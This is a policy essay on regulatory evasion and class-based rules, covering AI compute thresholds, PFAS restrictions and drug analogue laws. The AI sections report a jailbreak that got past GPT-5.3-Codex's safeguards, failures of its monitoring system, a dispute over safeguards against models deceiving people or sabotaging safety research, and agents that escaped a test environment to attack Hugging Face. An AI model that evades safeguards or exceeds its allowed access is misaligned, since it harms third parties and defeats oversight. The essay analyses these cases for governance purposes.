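Heidecke's reasoning resembles the exemption that the EU's Code of Practice introduced two months later for models no riskier than an assessed one. But the Code would have required OpenAI to look for differences between the models and send the AI Office a written justification. There was some reason to look, because Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiments, said within days of the release that the same fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o.

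This is fairly good evidence that a company's own label for a model can affect how much the public learns about its safety. It isn't evidence of evasion, since OpenAI had no legal duty to avoid, and publishing less does not prove that it tested less. California's law has since replaced the company's label with a compute threshold, so a developer has to report on a new model above 10^26 FLOP even if it considers the model unremarkable. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have covered it.

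### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a framework

SB 53 had been in force for five weeks when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, soon alleged that the release broke the law. The dispute was over which safeguards OpenAI's own framework required, and nobody contested that the law applied to the company.

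The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) classifies the model as OpenAI's first with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks at scale. The model succeeded at least once in 16 tries on 12 of 15 simulated attacks on a computer network, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It scored 90% on a test of how consistently it could exploit flaws in web applications, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

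According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that a High rating also required safeguards in case the model itself deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. The company replied that the framework required them only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and had added a note to the system card explaining what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

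OpenAI's policy is defensible, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage, but its evidence that the model had this limit was weaker. The system card acknowledges that the company had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, and OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently, applying the safeguards when it could not rule out dangerous cyber capability but concluding that they were unnecessary when it had no reliable test for autonomy.

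California has not announced a finding on the complaint, and the attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project has since made further allegations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published a new framework in May, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It had assessed the models under its older framework, which does not include loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

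The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex had far more testing than most software gets. Two security campaigns took more than 3,500 hours, and the American and British governments' AI institutes had early access. But testers in those campaigns used earlier models to test the system that blocks dangerous requests, and OpenAI assumed that the newer model would not change the results significantly. The UK institute did test the safeguards on the new model. In about ten hours, its staff wrote a single message that got past them for 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request.

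Companies usually avoid a threshold by changing the product, but here the company interpreted the rule more narrowly instead. That may be the easiest way to do it when a company writes its own rule.

### Release pace and testing time

If developers release models faster than anyone can test them, the fourth premise could become true without anyone trying to avoid a rule. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most evaluations of systemic risk.

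Seven weeks contain 35 business days, so four evaluations of 20 days each would not fit if Google did them one after another. They don't have to happen that way. The average number of models under evaluation at any time is the release rate multiplied by the length of each evaluation:

(4 ÷ 35) × 20 ≈ 2.3 models

A large company can run two or three evaluations at once. It can also start testing before a model is finished, as outside testers did with near-final versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, and reuse much of the preparation for models from the same family.

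The shortage is more likely to be outside the company. A few nonprofits and government institutes test models from every major developer, and their experts can't work on them all at once. Fast releases also leave less time to act on what the tests find. The red-teamers for GPT-5.3-Codex reported 132 confirmed cases in which the monitoring system failed to block something it should have, and OpenAI released the model while planning to fix these gaps gradually. So the pace still allows testing, but it encourages developers to rely on results from the previous model.

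### What a developer gains

Redesigning a model to avoid a rule pays only if being covered would be expensive, and under the American laws it usually isn't. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend $5 million on the assessments and reports for a new model. It could avoid them by training a slightly smaller model, but this would pay only if the weaker product cost it less than

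$5 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.05% of revenue

Few companies would take that chance in a market where customers switch quickly to the best model. A company that already has a model above the threshold would also save less than $5 million, because it would still need a safety framework and have to report incidents involving its covered models. The saving matters more to a developer that is about to cross the threshold for the first time. In the EU, where the maximum fines are much larger, a company has more reason to stay out of the regulated group.

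Developers face larger costs and delays when a model reaches one of their own capability thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had crossed a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work until it could improve security. OpenAI said that its stronger security for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). Such burdens give developers a stronger motive to set thresholds high, or interpret them narrowly, than to shrink a training run. Yet OpenAI still announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is evidence against the idea that companies will always avoid expensive classifications.

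The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* gives another reason for caution about the fifth premise, since a company looking for ways around a law would not normally ask for a stricter one. But OpenAI made the request after a serious incident, and a costly rule may burden its smaller rivals more. A company can also support a law in public and still read it narrowly in private.

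For now, an AI developer has a weaker motive for deliberate evasion than a chemical manufacturer facing a ban, because it can sell its model whether or not the model crosses the threshold. That motive would become much stronger if lawmakers replaced reporting requirements with bans.

### Models from developers outside the rule

A rival can supply the capability even if every regulated developer behaves well. When 3M stopped making PFOS, other producers took over. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could do the same in AI. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models.

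Such a model can escape the heavier American duties in several ways. Its training compute may be below 10^26 FLOP, as R1's was by a wide margin. Its developer may earn less than $500 million a year, or may have no staff or assets in the United States, so that a state would struggle to collect a fine. The EU's rules apply to open-weight models with systemic risk wherever the developer is based, but only if the developer places them on the European market.

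Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and they can keep using the model after the developer withdraws it. In this respect, an open-weight model is the closest thing in AI to a persistent chemical. A company that serves a closed model from its own data centers can block a dangerous use or switch the model off.

Strict rules at home would still do some good, although the usual reply is that they would only help foreign developers. If the best open models are six months behind, a rule that covers the frontier gives defenders six months to fix software flaws or prepare for new kinds of attack. The rule also still covers the models that most people use. But the delay gives only temporary protection. This limit exists even if nobody evades the rule, because a developer outside it can publish its best model without considering California law.

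### Where the chemical comparison breaks down

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to PFAS more broadly. It recounts that DuPont's toxicologists had evidence around 1961 that low doses enlarged rats' livers, and that the public learned of such hazards only after the chemicals had spread into clothing, packaging and water. The essay predicts that some harms from AI will build up in the same way. For example, software that ranks certain job applicants slightly lower each time may harm them as much as rejecting them outright would, while being much harder to notice.

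The essay is about slow evidence, and it does not argue that developers will replace restricted models with close relatives. It supports the five premises mainly in what it says about testing. It describes how American agencies in the 1970s reached very different estimates of a chemical's risk from the same studies, because they made different assumptions about how to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended separating the question of how large a risk is from the question of what to do about it. The essay warns that AI developers can blur the two, since the choice of evaluation may settle in advance whether a model is fit for release. With GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI itself chose the proxy tests for autonomy, judged the results and decided that they made further safeguards unnecessary.

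The essay also explains where the comparison fails. It describes the set of chemicals to regulate as reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and small changes can alter how safe they are. And because many AI systems produce text and images, restricting them raises free-expression questions that restricting an industrial solvent does not. The contrast in numbers is less sharp than the essay suggests, since PFAS alone include more than 10,000 chemicals. Its point about small changes is stronger, and the insecure-code experiments support it.

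If a known test can detect a danger in a replacement AI model, regulators can learn of it much sooner than they could with a replacement chemical. GenX was in use for years before its cancer study finished, whereas a developer can rerun most tests of a model's capabilities in days or weeks. This advantage disappears for harms that emerge only from long use by many people, which are the essay's main concern.

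The other large difference is that a chemical substitute usually only has to do the old job as well as before, while customers buy a new AI model because it does more than the old one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 50% more simulated attacks than its predecessor, though its results on a set of standalone hacking puzzles did not change. A regulator who assumed the new model was a near-copy would have badly underestimated its performance on the simulated attacks. The main worry with chemicals is that the replacement is as harmful as the original, but an ordinary AI successor may be more dangerous than any model the regulator has seen, even if the rule fully covers it.

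### Evasion and drift

There is no public evidence that a developer has reduced a training run to stay below a legal threshold, but such evidence would be hard to find. Ito and Sallee detected Japanese carmakers' response to regulation because cars bunched at the weights where the rules changed. AI models might similarly bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but most leading developers don't publish their compute, and too few models are near either line for a pattern to stand out.

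Drift, in which technology moves away from a rule without anyone intending it, has much better support. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A tenfold fall takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings:

3.3 × 8 ≈ 27 months

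At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP a little over two years later, and the American threshold would no longer cover the capability it first covered. The estimate is rough. With a range of 5 to 14 months per halving, the wait could be anywhere from about a year and a half to nearly four years. The estimate also leaves out post-training and extra computation at run time, which would make the training compute needed fall faster.

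A rule can also miss a danger because it applies at the wrong time. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The models were as close to the frontier as any, but the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, regards SB 53's narrower coverage as a mistake.

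The harm happened before release, so it did not depend on an untested variant reaching users. The state could still act. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in September, and the November lawsuit relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. General laws like these can reach conduct that a threshold misses, but only after someone has been harmed.

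Evasion and drift need different remedies. To prevent evasion, a regulator can make the developer prove that a model falls outside the rule, as the United States now does for some advanced chips, or can cover models designed to stay just below the line. These measures don't address drift, because an honest developer would satisfy them. To address drift, someone has to keep revising the threshold or add a second test based on performance, like the one in the early version of SB 1047.

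California's yearly review of its definition could serve this purpose. Orrick presents it mainly as a response to the opposite problem, in which growing compute brings more developers under the law. Raising the threshold to relieve them would exempt more of the efficient models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats which companies SB 53 should cover as a choice California still has to make, and describes the law as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. But a compute threshold also determines which models the evidence comes from. If the state hears only about models above 10^26 FLOP, it will learn least about the efficient models that would show the threshold was out of date.

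## Restricting a whole class: chemicals and synthetic drugs

A class-based restriction covers every member of a defined group, including members that nobody has made or tested yet. A manufacturer gains no legal advantage by designing a near-copy of a restricted product, because the rule already covers the copy. By contrast, a regulator who revises a threshold or adds one more chemical to a list is responding to products that already exist.

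The difficulty is deciding which substances belong to the class. A company needs to know whether a new substance belongs before investing in it, which is often before anyone has tested it.

### Four ways to draw the class

| What members share | Example | How to tell whether a new substance belongs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The EU's proposed PFAS restriction | Look at the molecule | Covers some members that may be harmless, and misses different molecules with the same effect |
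| Function | California's limits on flame retardants in furniture | Find out what the substance does in the product | Substances with the same job can have very different hazards |
| Hazard | The EU ban on selling carcinogens to consumers | Test it | Misses substances that nobody has tested |
| "Substantial similarity" to a listed item | The US Federal Analogue Act | Compare it with a listed drug, in court if necessary | People may not know the answer until a trial |

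Structure is the easiest to check, because a chemist can read it from a formula. Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reports that the EU has added a group of acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms to its list of persistent organic pollutants. PFOA, an eight-carbon acid from the same family, was already on the list. GenX, the best-known replacement for PFOA, has only six carbons, so a rule this narrow would not have covered it.

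A 2018 California law on furniture, mattresses and children's products defines the chemicals it limits by both function and structure. It applies to any chemical used to resist fire that belongs to one of several broad groups, including those with bromine, chlorine or phosphorus. The law therefore covers both PBDEs and the chlorinated organophosphates that replaced them in sofas.

A class defined by hazard most closely matches what regulators care about. EU law bars companies from selling officially classified carcinogens to the general public, and the Commission can add newly classified ones through a shortened procedure. But an untested replacement stays outside the class until someone shows it is hazardous, so this approach does little to prevent substitutions like that of BPS for BPA.

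### The EU's universal PFAS proposal

In early 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU restrict PFAS as a single class in nearly all uses. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* calls this the most comprehensive restriction ever proposed under REACH.

The definition is based on chemical structure and follows one the OECD published in 2021. A substance is a PFAS if it contains at least one carbon atom attached to two or three fluorine atoms (a CF2 or CF3 group) and to no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. The proposal leaves out a few subgroups that should break down completely. The class includes GenX and any future successor that contains a CF2 or CF3 group.

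Estimates of the number of PFAS vary widely. David Megson, an environmental chemist at Manchester Metropolitan University interviewed in *Confronting the Messy Reality of PFAS Regulation* (Strachan, 2026), cited counts of 256 commercially relevant PFAS, about 4,700 in an OECD list and over 10,000 in EPA databases. Counting every possible molecule with a CF2 or CF3 group could bring the figure to seven million. CMS estimates that the proposal covers around 14,000. Regulators can apply the rule without settling the number, because they only have to check whether a given molecule fits the definition.

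### Persistence as the common hazard

The members of the class differ greatly in toxicity, and most have never had a full set of tests. The five countries therefore based their case mainly on persistence, which nearly all PFAS share, or acquire when they break down into other PFAS. If a chemical enters the environment at a steady rate, the amount there stops growing only when as much breaks down each year as arrives:

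amount at balance = yearly emissions ÷ share that breaks down each year

Suppose factories release one tonne of a chemical a year. If half of what is in the environment breaks down each year, the amount levels off at two tonnes. If only a thousandth breaks down, it levels off at 1,000 tonnes after many centuries. A persistent chemical can therefore reach a harmful concentration even if it is only mildly toxic. Scientists may also discover the harm late, and stopping production won't remove what is already there.

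Almost 60 scientists made this argument to the British government in *Letter to UK Ministers from PFAS Experts on need for Regulation* (Cousins, Fletcher, Harrad and colleagues, 2024), writing that constantly rising concentrations make harmful effects more likely over time. The argument gives strong reason to expect the risk to rise, but it can't show when a PFAS with very small emissions would become dangerous, or whether that would happen within any period that matters to a regulator.

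A class definition also makes some kinds of enforcement easier. Laboratories routinely measure only about 40 PFAS, according to Megson, and can miss thousands of others. But they can burn a sample and measure the fluorine it releases, which gives a worst-case figure for total PFAS. Under a class rule, an inspector can use that figure to decide which products to examine more closely, but it would be of little use in enforcing a rule on one named PFAS.

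### The 2025 revision and the committees' opinions

A six-month public consultation in 2023 drew more than 5,600 comments, and in August 2025 the five countries published a revised proposal. It still covered the whole class, but for some sectors, such as semiconductors, the countries now considered strict emission controls instead of a ban, which would let companies keep using PFAS. They also assessed eight more groups of uses, including printing, explosives and military equipment.

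The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) then had to give an opinion on hazards and emissions, and its Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) on costs, benefits and alternatives. RAC's final opinion, adopted on 2 March 2026, confirmed that the risks justify a restriction on the whole group, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*. SEAC also supported a broad restriction, but with derogations (exceptions, usually for one use and a fixed period). In the European Rubber Journal's *PFAS committees back EU-wide restrictions, with derogations*, SEAC's chair, María Ottati, said these would keep the restriction "proportionate and workable".

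SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The opinion is not a ban, as ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) stresses. The Commission still has to draft the restriction, and the member states have to vote on it. The Commission's proposal is expected in 2027, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026). Companies would then probably have several more years before the rules applied.

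Treating PFAS as a class saved the committees from judging the hazards of thousands of substances separately, but they still had to assess the uses one by one. RAC reached provisional conclusions on the hazards of all PFAS in June 2024, according to the timetable in Enes and Mezzasalma's *Next steps ECHA assessment PFAS universal restriction under REACH*. The committees then worked through metal plating, mining, textiles and other sectors until the end of 2025. They did not evaluate the eight late additions in the same detail (ECHA slides, 2026).

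The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) helps to put this delay in proportion. It found that the EU takes five years on average to restrict one PFAS, and that manufacturers often replace it with another. Companies make and use about 1,400 PFAS. If the EU restricted 20 of them at a time, it would need

(1,400 ÷ 20) × 5 = 350 years

to deal with them all. The class process is much faster than that, but it has a cost of its own. The auditors found that the EU had not begun any other new PFAS restriction since the five countries made their proposal. Some governments decided not to wait. France, for example, banned PFAS in cosmetics and some textiles from January 2026.

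A class rule also needs inspectors. A third of EU member states did no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025, so some existing restrictions may have had less effect than their wording suggests.

### Fluoropolymers

The best argument against treating all PFAS alike concerns fluoropolymers such as PTFE (Teflon). Their molecules are far too large to pass into living cells, and they don't dissolve in water. A person with a PTFE-coated catheter is not exposed to anything like PFOA. Device manufacturers have warned that a blanket ban could disrupt supplies of more than 100,000 medical devices, many of which depend on these plastics, according to an article in The Global Regulatory Developments Journal (2026).

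Cousins and colleagues reply that regulators should consider the whole life of the plastic. Factories use smaller PFAS to make fluoropolymers, and other small PFAS can escape during use and disposal. One factory in Lancashire released an average of 738 kilograms a year of EEA-NH4, a PFOA replacement that is toxic to reproduction, into the River Wyre. If an exemption for the finished plastic also covered the chemicals used to make it, GenX would be exempt.

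This is a good reason not to exempt fluoropolymers completely, but it doesn't show that the EU has to ban them. If most of the harm comes from factories and waste, controlling those emissions might be enough. Manufacturers already make some fluoropolymers without fluorinated processing aids. RAC wants any derogation to come with a management plan for each site and a duty to report emissions. But such controls need more supervision than a ban, and the auditors' findings on supervision are not encouraging.

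The definition also covers some medicines. The antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) fits it because it contains a CF3 group, though nobody thinks its risks resemble PFOA's. Megson points out that a company can't change such a group in an approved drug without retesting the drug. For new products, though, he says a single fluorine atom could often replace the CF3 group and work just as well.

That change would take the molecule out of the class, as threshold avoidance does, but it would also remove the feature that regulators associate with persistence. Nvidia made no comparable change with the A800. A structural class works best when a company can't take a product out of it without also removing the hazard. The new molecule would still need testing, since the definition doesn't cover other dangers.

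### The British alternative

Britain's chemicals regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), chose a much narrower grouping in 2023. Its analysis of regulatory options covered a few hundred PFAS and excluded some fluoropolymers because of their low reactivity and toxicity. The HSE concluded it had too little evidence to reach a firm view of the hazards of most PFAS groups.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when data are missing. HSE bases each restriction on evidence about the substances it covers, so it is less likely to ban something harmless. Industry groups also argued that some sectors, such as hydrogen production, had no good alternatives. Cousins, Megson and colleagues replied that HSE had mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence of safety. They also warned that restricting a narrow group leaves the same loophole as restricting a single substance, because manufacturers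 can switch to a PFAS just outside the group.

Britain's record so far supports the complaint that narrow grouping is slow. *The Global Regulatory Developments Journal* counts only two PFAS restricted under the UK's version of REACH: PFOA and a perfluorinated silane. But the EU's universal restriction isn't in force yet, so we can't tell which approach prevents more harm. The British government plans to bring its chemicals rules closer to the EU's by 2028.

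### Fourteen groups of flame retardants

In a 2019 report on organohalogen flame retardants, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined how to form a class of chemicals. These flame retardants contain carbon bonded to a halogen such as bromine or chlorine. Health and consumer groups had petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban them in children's products, furniture, mattresses and the casings of electronics. The commission voted 3–2 in 2017 to begin work on a rule and asked the Academies how to assess the hazards of such a large group.

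The Academies' committee listed 161 of these flame retardants and compared their structures, physical and chemical properties and predicted biological activity with those of other organohalogens. It found nothing that set the flame retardants apart as a group. Their common feature was their use, which doesn't determine how a chemical affects the body. The committee therefore rejected treating them as a single class when assessing hazards.

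It then sorted the chemicals into 14 subclasses by structural features, such as two carbon rings joined by an oxygen atom, and used predictions of biological activity to help decide which structures belonged together. PBDEs fell into one subclass, chlorinated tris and other halogenated organophosphates into another, and brominated relatives of bisphenol A into a third.

For each subclass, regulators would collect the available studies. If the well-studied members had similar effects, regulators could apply those findings to the untested ones, much as a company does in read-across. If the studies conflicted, regulators could divide the subclass, gather more data or make a cautious assumption about the members they knew least about.

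Both sides of the debate over regulating chemicals by class cite the report. In Kimbrough's *Should potentially harmful chemicals be appraised by class*, the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, quotes the report's conclusion that flame retardants "cannot be evaluated as a single class". Supporters of class rules quote a different passage, which says that assessing broad subclasses is "still a class approach" and that assessing hundreds of chemicals individually is unrealistic. The committee did reject a single class, but it did not recommend going back to assessing one chemical at a time.

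The 14 subclasses would not have prevented the best-known substitution in this field, furniture makers' move from PBDEs to chlorinated tris. The two belong to different subclasses, so restricting only the PBDE subclass would have left chlorinated tris legal. Structure and biology are a good basis for predicting which untested chemicals share a hazard, but function may be a better guide to which chemical a manufacturer will choose next, because the replacement has to do the same job. Regulators could address this by assessing all the subclasses at about the same time, or by combining function and structure as California did.

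### Six Classes

The Green Science Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group in California, defines its classes much more broadly. Its "Six Classes" are PFAS, flame retardants, bisphenols and phthalates, antimicrobials, certain solvents, and certain metals. Some of these are grouped by structure, such as PFAS, and others by function, such as solvents and antimicrobials.

The institute uses the list for research, education and voluntary purchasing, and does not propose banning everything on it. A hospital or retailer can use it to identify products that need a closer look. The American Chemistry Council objects that members of such broad classes "do not share uniform hazard, exposure, or risk characteristics". It also cites Vermont's environmental agency, which concluded after more than a year of review that regulating PFAS as a class was not feasible. These objections are stronger against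 a ban than against a screening list, because listing a harmless chemical for screening leads to an unnecessary check rather than a ban.

Kimbrough also reports some evidence from flame retardants that removing a whole group of chemicals can reduce exposure. In 2013 California changed its fire-safety standard so that manufacturers no longer needed flame retardants in furniture foam. A study published in 2026 found that the level of flame retardants in people's bodies halved in about 1.4 years if they replaced their old furniture, compared with 2.6 to 5.2 years if they kept it.

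The participants chose for themselves whether to buy a new sofa, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The result also doesn't test a class ban, because the new standard didn't prohibit the chemicals. It removed the reason for using them, so manufacturers didn't need a replacement.

### The Federal Analogue Act

The EU's PFAS restriction isn't in force yet, so nobody can observe how manufacturers will respond to it. Drug law provides older evidence, because governments have restricted classes of synthetic drugs for decades. Drug makers quickly look for unlisted substitutes. The main difference is that many drug sellers are willing to break the law, while most chemical companies would stop selling a banned product.

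The US Congress passed the Federal Analogue Act in 1986, after underground chemists began selling altered versions of fentanyl and other listed drugs. The act applies to a substance if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, the two strictest legal categories. Most courts also require either a similar effect on the nervous system or evidence that the seller intended or claimed one. If the substance is intended for human consumption, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug. Sellers responded by labelling their products "bath salts" or "not for human consumption".

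The act doesn't define substantial similarity, and chemists have no agreed way to measure it. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the act too vague to apply to the drug AET. Expert witnesses had disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to that of a listed hallucinogen, and so had the government's own chemists.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), Stephen McFadden, who had sold bath salts to a shop in Virginia, argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the bath salts were analogues under the act. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know the law.

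McFadden also argued that the act would be unconstitutionally vague without the strict requirement he wanted. The Court answered that requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge reduces vagueness, because it protects people who don't know what they are selling. But this requirement doesn't define where the class ends. A jury decides whether a substance is similar enough, and its verdict doesn't bind the next jury, so prosecutors may need experts to argue the same point again in another trial.

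### Fentanyl-related substances

In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily placed all fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. It had been banning new versions of fentanyl one at a time, but others kept appearing. The new class consists of molecules that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five specified kinds of structural change. A chemist can apply that definition without a jury having to judge how similar a molecule is to fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the temporary order, then made the class's Schedule I status permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act.

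Critics objected that the class included substances nobody had tested. Government scientists found that most of those they examined acted like fentanyl, but a few had little or no opioid activity. Wrongly including a substance matters more in criminal law than in chemical law, because someone can go to prison for selling something harmless. Under the 2025 act, trafficking 100 grams of a mixture containing a fentanyl-related substance carries a minimum sentence of ten years. Researchers also worried that Schedule I rules would hinder the search for medicines and overdose treatments, and the act simplified some of their paperwork in response.

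The number of new variants fell after the class order. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that law enforcement encounters with fentanyl-related substances were about 90% lower in 2018–19 than in 2016–17. The order probably explains only part of the drop. China, the main source of these substances, controlled them as a class in May 2019. The DEA had also banned some of the most common versions by name before 2018, and traffickers had less use for variants once Mexican producers could supply cheap fentanyl.

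American overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to nearly 74,000 in 2022, even though fewer new variants were appearing. Fentanyl itself had been illegal without a prescription for decades, so the class order could not change its legal status. Para-fluorofentanyl, which the United States had banned by name in the 1980s, also spread through the drug supply in 2020 and 2021. Class control removed the legal advantage of inventing a new variant, but traffickers willing to sell a banned drug didn't need that advantage.

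### Nitazenes

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that a Swiss drug company developed in the 1950s and never brought to market. They act on the same receptor as fentanyl, and some are more potent, but they have a different core structure and so fall outside the fentanyl class. One of them, isotonitazene, appeared in North America and Europe in 2019. The DEA banned it in 2020 and then had to keep banning other nitazenes by name, including seven in a single order in 2022.

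Deaths followed in several places. Tennessee recorded no overdose deaths involving nitazenes in 2019, 10 in 2020 and 42 in 2021. Nitazenes were involved in nearly half of Estonia's drug deaths in 2023. Six of the seven new opioids that European countries reported to the EU's early warning system that year were nitazenes, as were all seven in 2024.

Class control of fentanyl probably explains much of the change in which new opioids suppliers in China chose to make. Nitazenes had been in the scientific literature for 60 years, but they entered the market soon after the American and Chinese class controls. Suppliers could still sell them openly when they could no longer sell new fentanyls.

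The evidence that class control caused the wider spread of nitazenes is much weaker. If class control had driven dealers away from fentanyl, the largest shift should have been in the United States, but fentanyl still dominated the market there and nitazenes remained a small part of it. In Europe, dealers may have wanted a substitute for heroin after the Taliban banned opium poppies in Afghanistan in 2022, and Estonia had lost most of its fentanyl supply after police raids in 2017. There is also no good comparison group, because China's controls affected buyers in many countries at once.

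Governments have since begun to control nitazenes as a class too, including Britain in January 2025 and China that July. But some opioids belong to neither class, such as brorphine, which appeared on the American market around 2020. Controlling a structural class forces suppliers to find a different kind of molecule. This is harder than altering a familiar one, though old research papers can make the search much easier.

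Britain had already tried a class defined by effect. Its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 bans the supply of almost anything that people take to alter their mental state, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Shops could not get around the ban by switching to a drug with a different molecule, and most of them stopped selling. A government review in 2018 found that more than 300 retailers had closed or stopped selling such drugs, while street dealers had taken over much of the supply. A chemical manufacturer with a factory, a brand and customers who expect it to obey the law is in much the same position as the shops.

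## Defining a class of AI capabilities

An AI law could cover a capability class, a group of AI systems defined by something they can do, whatever the model, much as Britain's law on psychoactive drugs defines a class of substances by their effect. One such class might be AI systems that can break into a company's network without human help. A developer couldn't avoid that class by renaming a model or training a new one with less compute, because the model could still break into networks.

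Lawmakers could also define a class by training compute, intended use, the model a system was derived from, or its developer. These definitions differ in who can check whether a model belongs to the class and how early they can check.

### Five possible definitions

A developer can estimate training compute from its plans before training starts, and an inspector could later check the figure against records of which chips ran and for how long. But a compute threshold covers large models that can't do anything dangerous and misses small ones that can. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet California's vetoed SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

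Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a run that crashed, or to try a technique that didn't work. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its use might count as training. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not the other.

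Measuring a capability requires testing a model that has been at least partly built. The developer can test it first, and outside evaluators can repeat the test if they have access. A definition based on measured capability comes closest to what worries regulators, but it omits models whose abilities the test failed to bring out. It may also include models that pose little risk, such as one that finds software flaws but is available only to one company's security team.

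A regulator can often tell what a system is for from its design, contracts and advertising before it goes on sale. This works well for a tool with one job. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a class of systems intended for hacking would omit the models that are best at hacking. The class could also include a simple program that teaches students about computer security.

A definition based on descent would cover a listed model and everything that developers build from it. A developer's records show which model it started with, and outsiders can sometimes confirm this by comparing the weights of two public models. Membership is clear as soon as work on the descendant begins. But a popular open model can have thousands of descendants, most of them harmless, while a model as dangerous as the listed one falls outside the class if a rival trained it from scratch. The regulator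 also needs another definition to choose which models to list.

A class defined by developer might include every model from a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI. An auditor can check the spending in the company's accounts, even before the company has trained a model. However, the class would include all of the company's harmless models and miss dangerous models from companies that spend less.

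### One example under all five definitions

Suppose a regulator is worried about AI that can break into computer networks, and considers a model dangerous if it succeeds in more than 50% of a set of simulated attacks. The table shows how each definition classifies four hypothetical models. For the definition based on descent, we assume the regulator has listed the flagship and the open model that the outsider used.

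| Model | Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Succeeds in over 50% of attacks | Made for hacking | Listed, or descended from a listed model | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large flagship, sold as a general assistant | Yes (3 × 10^26) | Yes (80%) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small model that the same company trained on the flagship's answers, sold for programming | No (5 × 10^24) | Yes (80%) | No | Only if learning from answers counts as descent | Yes |
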